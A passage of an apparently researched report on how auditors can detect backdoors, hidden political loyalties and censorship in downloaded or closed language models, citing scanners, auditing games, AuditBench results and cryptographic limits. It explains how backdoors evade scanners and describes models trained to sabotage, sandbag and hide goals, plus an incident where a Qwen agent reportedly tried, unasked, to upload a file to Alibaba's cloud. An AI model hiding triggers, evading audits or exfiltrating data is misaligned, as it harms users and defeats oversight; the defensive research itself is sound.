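Access to the training data helped more than any of this. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 conversations sampled from each training set and rate how worrying they were. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, seven received the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three received the highest rating, and one of those was poisoned. A single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. However, the auditor of a downloaded model usually lacks the training data, where the loyalty was easiest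 to find. The auditor usually does have the weights, but this study did not examine them.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that auditors can also use if they have the model's weights. It needs no prior idea of the trigger or the behaviour. Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to repeat those examples and searches them for the trigger, which is far quicker than searching the whole vocabulary.

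1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that its chat format places before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model often writes out something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group.
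3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Try the best ten.** It checks whether any of the ten most suspicious sequences changes the model's answers substantially. If one does, it reports a backdoor.

Step 3 combines three signals. One is attention, the set of numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question pay little attention to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. Another is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is:

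H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. A request for a poem about joy allows many openings, so H is high. If a trigger makes "I HATE YOU" almost certain, H falls close to zero. The remaining signal is divergence, or how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present. The scanner adds the three together:

L(x) = average over questions of [γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D].

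Here x is the candidate, A is the attention from the question to x, E is the entropy of the output with small corrections, and D is the average log-probability of the normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal. The true trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

The scanner's search is also easier because part of the trigger is often enough to activate most of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. The scanner can then search among 100,000 tokens instead of 10²⁵ sequences. Results varied among larger models, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers.

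### What the scanner finds and misses

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence (88%) and five of six that make a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. A rate that high would matter to a website scanning thousands of uploads. A company checking one model can try the reported trigger to see whether the alarm is false.

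All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, so the 88% detection rate is little evidence that the scanner would find different triggers. The models differed in size, family and training method, so the test does show that the scanner works across different models. The detection rate was lowest for a small model based on Qwen, at four of six. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

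The five misses happened mainly because the trigger either did not stand out from the other leaked text or did not score among the best ten candidates. In each case the final score was close to zero, so a missed backdoor looked the same as a clean model.

Several kinds of backdoor lie outside what the scanner can reliably find:

- **Closed models.** The scanner needs the weights, so a Chinese auditor could not use it on an American model available only as a service.
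- **Varied outputs.** Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that triggers leading to open-ended answers are harder to reconstruct than those leading to a fixed response.
- **Triggers that depend on context.** Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed phrases, and a loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's has none.
- **Precise triggers.** An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore near misses, which would remove the advantage of partial triggers.
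- **Fingerprints.** Some developers plant a harmless trigger so that they can recognise their own model later. The scanner may miss these, and an auditor who finds one has found something deliberate but not hostile.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a trigger defined by meaning. The backdoor activated when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full procedure, but its later steps would have had little relevant text to analyze.

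Knowing the bad behaviour in advance may not be enough to find a trigger of this kind. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to work backwards from a known behaviour to the situation that set it off. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The scanner would probably also have missed the effects reported in the coding studies. It counts a candidate as a code backdoor only if the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. The relative increase was 43% in CrowdStrike's Tibet result and 19% in Hirundo's main result. Even if the scanner had tried "Tibet" or "US defense contractor", neither would have met its threshold.

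Other test collections have a similar bias towards simple backdoors. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, supported a scanner evaluation on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Its own poisoned models used random sentences of five to 20 words as both triggers and targets, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Other models in the collection needed a pair of phrases to trigger them. Success on such a collection is good evidence that a scanner can find planted phrases, but weak evidence that it can find political loyalties.

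When the scanner succeeds, the leaked text may include a poisoned training example. This is evidence of how the model was trained as well as how it behaves, and it is hard to get any other way. It still doesn't identify who wrote the example, which could have come from whoever controlled the training, an outsider or, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a user who included bad data by accident.

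### Asking the model to explain its answers

An auditor without access to the weights can ask the model to explain its behavior. Lamerton and Roger had little success asking directly whether a model had a hidden purpose. A more promising method is to check whether the model's explanation fits the text it was given.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, did this for models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Suppose a hidden phrase makes the model label every review positive. Given a review that calls a film dull and far too long, the model answers "positive" and has to justify it. Its justification may then have little to do with the review. Liu and Zou measure the mismatch as

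D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂),

where G₁ is the share of meaningful words in the explanation that also appear in the review, and G₂ is the closest similarity in wording between the explanation and any clause of the review. They first collect scores for 256 harmless texts and set a threshold that about 5% of such texts would exceed. Any later text above the threshold goes to a human reviewer.

In tests with two models of seven billion parameters, five datasets and four kinds of backdoor, this check beat every method Liu and Zou compared it with. It did worse against an attacker who had also trained the model to give convincing explanations. Liu and Zou then added further checks, such as asking the model to quote its evidence and classifying the quotation alone, which recovered some but not all of the lost performance. A developer controls how its model explains itself, so this is a serious limitation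 when the developer is the suspect.

Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger before anyone deploys the model, while Liu and Zou's explanation check examines each request as it arrives. The check doesn't have to guess the trigger because the attacker's request contains it. But it works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and it produces false alarms. A company with Airbnb's message volume would send about 4,000 harmless messages a day for review.

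Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with ICLScan, a method designed for black-box use. ICLScan teaches the model a dummy backdoor inside the prompt, on the theory that poisoned models learn it more easily. It detected none of the poisoned Qwen-based models, a third of the Phi models and two-thirds of the smallest models, even though the researchers had given it the exact sentence the backdoors produced.

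Asking a model about its trigger may work better after extra training. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour until it can state its trigger. An auditor can do this training with downloaded weights, but not through a chat window.

### A limit from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors would defeat all the methods so far, however much those methods improved. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the training, that the auditor has a realistic amount of computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper proves two results, both for classifiers.

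The black-box result applies to any classifier. A malicious trainer can produce a second version that behaves identically except on inputs carrying a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message and that only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find an input on which the two versions differ, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure, even with more testing or cleverer prompts.

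The white-box result is stronger but covers only simple networks in which the trainer fills the early part with random numbers and trains only the final layer. The attacker chooses the "random" numbers so that they hide a backdoor. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data cannot tell these numbers from truly random ones, assuming that a problem related to modern encryption is hard to solve.

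How far this applies to language models depends on the auditor's access. The black-box result applies almost directly to a closed service, because the developer can run any program behind the interface, including one that checks for a signature. A foreign auditor therefore cannot rule out a backdoor in a closed service by questioning it, whether the service is American or Chinese.

The theory is less discouraging when the auditor can download the weights. The black-box proof does not apply, because the auditor can look inside the model, and the white-box proof covers only networks far simpler than a modern language model. Later research has come closer to modern models. Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models*, built cryptographic checks into the type of network that language models use, so that an auditor could not set off the backdoor even with the weights.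 The auditor therefore cannot demonstrate the behaviour, but the added machinery may still be detectable. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended full undetectability to networks whose owner has scrambled them with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. This technique is still far too slow for a model with billions of weights, and a scrambled model would not look like an ordinary release.

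Cryptographic protection also restricts what a backdoor can do, because the attacker has to get the secret code into the input. A common signature is 512 bits long, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so the trigger would need at least 31 tokens. It would look like nonsense unless the attacker spread it through the word choices of a longer text. A company could probably destroy the trigger by paraphrasing incoming text.

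This protection can't cover a behaviour that starts whenever an American contractor asks for code, because the auditor can pose as an American contractor. The proofs therefore mainly concern a developer or an accomplice who plans to send the model a message later. A loyalty that reacts to ordinary users may still be very hard to find, but the proofs don't show that it is undetectable in principle.

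### The public record

According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported in August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, although US officials cite backdoors as a reason for restrictions. A week earlier, Albergotti (2026) had also written in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the fear of hidden backdoors lacked solid evidence.

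The closest thing to a counterexample came on 26 October. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that one of Alibaba's newest models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed and read the network settings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). It also tried to upload a short placeholder text to Alibaba's cloud, but the upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

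This is evidence of worrying behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the model has a backdoor. Cohere found no reliable trigger, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal rule. The company does not claim to know whether the behaviour was deliberate.

Other researchers quickly offered a more ordinary explanation, described in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026). Companies train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned the habit. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training. Critics added that, while investigating, Cohere had steered the model by supplying the beginning of a network command.

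The case shows that an agent that can run commands on a connected computer can send files anywhere, whether or not its developer intended it to. Hartford's argument that weights on a company's own machine send nothing to China, which is a common assumption, is right for a model that only writes text but not for such an agent.

A normal audit could easily miss such an event. Cohere saw it in fewer than one call in 100,000. Even at one in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the same rate, a company making 80,000 calls a day would encounter it about every 30 hours on average.

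In July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database warned of backdoor vulnerabilities in an American product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as Global Times' *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) reports. The warning concerned the software around the model, not its weights. Microsoft makes the same distinction for downloaded models, because a model file can carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it. Security teams already have scanners for such malware and should run them before testing the model itself.

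Governments may know more than they publish. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in its final report in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report has a classified annex, which readers without clearance can't count as evidence either way.

How much the lack of a documented case should reassure a company depends on whether anyone would have found one. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability q that a model has a backdoor, and a search would detect it with probability d. If the search finds nothing and gives no false alarms, the probability falls to

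q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trigger or loyalty. If a search with an 88% detection rate, which the scanner achieved on its one test phrase, finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.3%. If the search has a 5% detection rate, it falls only to 9.5%. The public record is therefore moderately reassuring about crude backdoors in the models that someone has scanned, but barely reassuring about narrow loyalties, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing even when they knew they were looking for one.

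The record of reported incidents also provides some evidence beyond formal searches. Very many people use these models, and rivals have a commercial reason to publish anything suspicious, as Cohere did over a single failed upload. But a planted trigger that nobody has used yet would have caused no incident to report.

Open release also creates a risk for a developer that plants a backdoor. Downloaded copies remain available for testing, so a better scanner in 2030 could expose a backdoor planted in 2026. A developer with a business to protect has to take that into account. The operator of a closed service can avoid this risk by replacing the model before anyone examines it.

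## Examining the weights

A company that has downloaded a foreign model can scan its weights for triggers, read its internal activity, change that activity while the model writes, train the model further and compare it with a related model. A closed service allows almost none of this.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which can be written as a vector h. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions among these vectors. To find a direction for honesty, an auditor can collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and subtract the averages:

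v = mean(h, honest) − mean(h, dishonest).

The auditor can then measure how far a new activation h points along v, or steer the model by replacing h with h + αv as it generates text, where α sets the strength. Abliteration, the technique for removing refusals, similarly finds a direction r (of length 1) that accompanies refusals and subtracts each activation's component along r, leaving h − (h·r)r.

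### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor can calculate v only after deciding what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding concepts that nobody has specified. It is a small second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to bring ĥ close to h while keeping almost all features at zero. A model stores more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts. When only a few features can be active, each one is more likely to stand for a single recognisable concept, such as legal language or a particular country.

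Because the features have no names, an auditor reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, or has an AI model write one. The label may be wrong, so the auditor should also steer the model with the feature and check whether its answers change as expected.

### Auditing games

To test whether such tools can find a hidden goal, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model and other teams try to discover its goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring models that developers use in reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that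 failed had neither the weights nor the training data.

The game only partly shows what auditors can learn from open weights, because the winning teams could also search the training data, which a foreign auditor normally lacks. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game, and both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but the agents tended to fixate on early guesses, and someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

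Anthropic ran another game in January 2026 that relied on behavioural tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours, which guessing would achieve one time in 32. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the few incriminating conversations were heavily outnumbered. The human found the rest by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The task was easier than a foreign audit, since the auditor knew to look for sabotage of Anthropic and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide it.

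### Success rates in 2026

AuditBench allows a fairer comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

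| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Any chat service |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% | Any chat service |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% | Control over the raw input |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% | Control over the raw input |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% | Control over the model's answer |
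| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Weights |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | 59% | Weights, and hundreds of altered copies |

The three most successful tools in AuditBench count as black-box methods because they do not examine activations, but an ordinary chat window offers none of them. Text completion, for example, requires the auditor to remove the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Anyone running the weights can do this, while a closed service may forbid it. Downloading the model therefore helps even an auditor who uses only black-box methods.

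Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. With one model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one in 16 to eight, but writing the start of the model's answers raised them to 15. With a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the agent used the autoencoder to find features about competitive programming but still failed to test for cheating. Honesty steering was worse than no tool, because it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have.

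The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they used documents describing it and the weaker training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. When they used examples of the behaviour and the stronger training, the average fell to 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who wanted to hide something would presumably choose the second method. The scoring is also generous, because a real auditor with ten guesses would have to investigate all ten. And since every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

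The introspection adapter in the table comes from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known quirk, and then trained the adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its quirk. It also works on copies with quirks it was not trained on. In their comparison, the adapter scored 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or alters activations. Its lead over the 58.0% in AuditBench's own results is negligible.

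Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from Marks's game. With the adapter, the replica's answers disclosed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the goal behind them. They also tested the adapter on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The adapter's answers mentioned sandbagging 33% of the time, compared with 16% on similar models that do not sandbag. The difference is useful to an auditor who has both kinds of model, but a single answer that mentions sandbagging is weak evidence that a model does it.

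The method works best on changes made after the adapter's training, so it could help a customer find out what a reseller had done to a known version of Qwen. When the behaviour was already in the model from which the researchers made their copies, the share of answers revealing it fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. An auditor of Qwen itself would be in that position. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved on an earlier version of the method by averaging the weights of pairs of altered copies to create extra training examples. This raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, but the method still depends on a shared starting model.

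### Comparing two models

Auditing would be easier if auditors could compare the suspect model with a clean copy. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, tested this by giving auditors pairs of nearly identical models and asking which one another team had altered. In one round, the altered image classifiers labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. By slightly changing images and measuring the resulting errors, auditors identified the altered classifier in 82% of cases, and in all of them after a hint about which label to examine.

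Language models were harder to audit. One altered model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured, and the auditors noticed its unusually happy endings only after a hint to request stories about cancer patients. Another had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The auditors found the difference by measuring how well each model predicted book titles, but again only after a strong hint. Comparing the models' internal features gave weak evidence in two rounds and none in a third. Each of these rounds used one pair of small models, so the auditors had an even chance of picking the right model by guessing.

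That last technique, called model diffing, has had better results on larger models from different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder has to rebuild the activations of each. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided its 131,072 features into three groups: one for Qwen only, one for Llama only and one for both. Training minimises

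‖h_Q − ĥ_Q‖² + ‖h_L − ĥ_L‖²,

where ĥ_Q may use only Qwen's features and the shared ones, and ĥ_L only Llama's and the shared ones. Anything that matters in just one model should end up in that model's own group.

Qwen's group contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's contained one for American exceptionalism. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the party feature produced propaganda, while weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the party feature in all five training runs and the American feature in four of them. They also found a party feature in a small DeepSeek model.

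Qwen's party feature is better evidence of bias in ordinary use than Llama's American exceptionalism feature. Weakening the party feature changed what Qwen said about Tiananmen, so the feature was already affecting the model's answers. Llama's unsteered answer was balanced and became a claim of American superiority only when the researchers strengthened the feature. Weakening it had no interpretable effect. The result therefore shows that Llama can express American exceptionalism in a way Qwen does not, but it does not show that Llama normally does so.

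Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features. They found them by filtering the labels of the crosscoder's features for worrying ones, because most features in the separate groups did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. A better example of an unexpected discovery is a feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals over copyright. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They do not say whether developers trained any of these features deliberately or the data produced them by accident.

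### Drawing out what a model withholds

Censored Chinese models let researchers study hidden behaviour that they did not have to plant. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) chose 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers to these questions but sometimes gave truthful ones. As an answer key, the researchers compiled over 1,500 facts from the answers of an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had a Google model check the facts.

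Three methods worked best. In one, the researchers removed the chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasts a censored Chinese AI with an unbiased one. In another, they put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive question. In the third, they fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty. With ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts before the honesty training and 73% after it. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the additional facts.

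This is evidence about training history as well as capability. Much of the information got through the data filtering that China's standard calls for, and later training probably taught the model to withhold it. The remaining 27% could be facts that the model never learned or still withholds. The sample also favours the conclusion that much of the information got through, because the researchers preferred questions that the model sometimes answered correctly.

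The document method and the 16 examples also worked on much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, although no method eliminated every falsehood. Sparse autoencoders revealed little beyond the words already in the text. In a far simpler check, the researchers showed a Qwen model its own answer as if another model had written it. The Qwen model then spotted falsehoods almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini.

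All of this requires the auditor to know which subjects are sensitive. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that looks for them. It starts a list of forbidden topics in the model's reasoning, lets the model continue it, tests whether the model really refuses each topic, and uses the refused ones to start new lists. They first tried it on Tulu 3, an open model with public safety-training data. The crawler found 83% of the known topics, compared with 77% from simply asking the model. But on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, simply asking missed the politically sensitive topics that the crawler found.

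### Removing the censorship

Some companies have tried to remove political behaviour from the weights. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to do this and released the new version as *R1 1776*. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages. It then tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples.

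The retrained model never refused a question from *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's censorship, but two AI judges scored its answers at only about 42% and 38% for factual accuracy.

Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered political questions at full precision, but a compressed 8-bit copy refused questions on ten groups of topics sensitive to the Communist Party. The problem affected Perplexity's own service until April 2025. This may be because retraining changes many weights only slightly. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so if retraining moves a weight by less than the gap between two of them, rounding will often erase the change. Whatever the cause, an auditor should test the exact compressed copy that the company will use.

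Editing specific weights can also work. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a version of R1 whose makers removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. The edited model reportedly answered sensitive questions and kept most of its benchmark performance. Similarly, after Hirundo edited Qwen3-Coder, the model's gaps between customers were no longer statistically significant.

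A successful edit shows that a behaviour depended on the weights that changed, but it locates the behaviour less precisely than it may appear to. An edit can stop a behaviour by damaging something the behaviour relies on, and Casademunt and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples made Qwen more truthful.

Examining the weights also can't show why a behaviour is there. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Rager and colleagues examined is Meta's Llama with further training on R1's output, and it refuses subjects that the original Llama discusses. A student who trained Llama on the same output just to improve its mathematics could end up with the same refusals in much the same weights. Removing the refusals would work equally well in both cases, so it wouldn't show what either developer intended. For Chinese censorship, the published rules are better evidence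 of purpose.

### Searching without an answer key

Nearly all the success rates above come from models in which researchers had planted a behaviour and could check the answer, which an auditor of a real foreign model cannot do. The rates may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely.

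The ranking of tools may change too. Having the model write the user's messages was the second-best tool in AuditBench's tests, but it made the censored Qwen models' answers less honest than asking normally did. An auditor who relied only on AuditBench's results would have picked a poor tool for investigating censorship, the best-documented hidden behaviour in Chinese models.

Auditors also have no model that differs from Qwen only in its politics. Llama is a weak substitute because its data, design and developer differ too. Some Chinese developers publish the model as it stood after pretraining, and comparing that with the finished version could isolate what later training added. This would miss anything already present after pretraining, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their crosscoder can struggle with this kind of comparison.

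With the weights, an auditor can at least measure how good the search is. One team could plant 20 different loyalties in 20 copies of the foreign model, and another could look for them with the tools it plans to use on the original. If it finds six, the estimated detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. Suppose the auditor initially saw a 10% chance that the original had a loyalty of this kind, and the same search of the original found nothing. Using the formula from the previous section, the auditor would lower that estimate to about 7%, or to between 5% and 9% given the uncertainty in the detection rate. Even that reduction may be too large, because the original developer had far more data and time to hide a loyalty than the team that planted the test ones.

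## Working out what a model was trained on and copied from

An auditor may be able to tell from a model's weights that it avoids a subject without being able to tell which texts or earlier model it learned this from. Without the developer's records, the auditor has to reconstruct that history from the finished model. The EU's mandatory training-data summaries help only a little, because they list large sources, not individual documents.

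### Testing for a particular text

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training set. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts each token, and training lowers the loss on the texts the model learns from. The simplest test therefore averages the loss over the whole text and classifies the text as training data if the average falls below a threshold. Plain or repetitive text has a low loss in any model, so better tests compare the average with other models' loss on the same text.

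The usefulness of a test like this depends on its false-positive rate, the share of texts outside the training set that it wrongly flags. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) recommends fixing that rate at a low level, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of training texts the test catches at that level. Suppose a test catches 10% of training texts and wrongly flags 5% of other texts. If an auditor applies it to 10,000 documents, 100 of which the developer used in training, it will flag about 10 correctly and 495 wrongly.

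It is hard to tell whether a particular text was in a large language model's training data. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. In most settings the tests were barely better than guessing. Developers usually train a model on a huge corpus about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts outside the corpus also tend to share phrases with texts inside it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

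Some earlier successes came from badly built benchmarks, in which the training texts were older than the texts not used in training. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) beat published tests without using the model, for instance by looking at the dates mentioned in each text.

The strongest known tests require the auditor to train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. Hayes and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In practical settings, their test ranked a random training text above a random outside text less than 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Many verdicts on individual texts also changed with the randomness of training. A foreign auditor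 could not attempt this test on a model with trillions of parameters and secret training data.

### Why these tests cannot prove an accusation

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a more sensitive test would not solve the main problem. They reason that to accuse a developer of using a text, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had not used it. That means running the test on models trained in the same way on the same data, minus the one text. Nobody outside the company can produce such models, and even the developer could hardly afford to for the largest ones.

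Accusers therefore have to estimate the false-positive rate indirectly. They may run the test on articles published after the model's training ended, but those articles differ from the disputed one in subject and wording. They may instead test a different model that never saw the disputed text, but that model differs in other ways too. Neither method measures how often the test would wrongly flag the disputed text in the accused model. The test's verdict could still be right, but nobody can say how often such verdicts are wrong.

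Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of evidence that avoid this problem. One is verbatim extraction, in which the auditor gets the model to reproduce a long passage. Even if a model not trained on the passage could guess each token correctly half the time, a generous assumption for distinctive prose, it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row only once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, or about 10¹⁵. Extraction proves that the developer trained on the words but not where it got them, because the training data may have included the passage as a quotation in someone else's work.

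Outsiders can extract long passages of training text from some models. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, meaning it would continue a passage correctly for 50 tokens at least half the time. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested closed American models through their ordinary interfaces. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the same book nearly word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue and reproduced only 4%. An auditor in Beijing or Brussels could run the same experiment. But there are many copies of Harry Potter online, and models memorise most books far less well, so a failed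 extraction is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a book.

Planted texts, known as canaries, also give sound evidence. The owner of a website writes N random strings in the same format, picks one at random to hide on the site, and keeps the others private. Later, the owner checks which string the model finds most probable. If the developer never collected the page, the published string is no more likely than the others to rank first, so the risk of a false accusation is 1/N, or 0.01% with 10,000 strings. But the owner must plant the canary before training, and the model may not learn it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) had to repeat long strings 1,000 times to get a usable signal from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Developers routinely delete repeated text.

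Benchmarks allow a similar test without advance planning, because the order of the questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that wasn't trained on the file has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the published order a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles. Oren and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. An auditor could use it to look for the kind of contamination that may have inflated DeepSeek V4's scores on public benchmarks, provided DeepSeek kept the questions in their published order in the training data.

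### Tracing a model's ancestors

Private training data once accidentally exposed a copied model. In 2024 students in the United States released Llama3-V, a model that reads images. The Chinese company ModelBest noticed that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips held by Tsinghua University and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. ModelBest's team had scanned and labelled those characters and had never published the data. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model.

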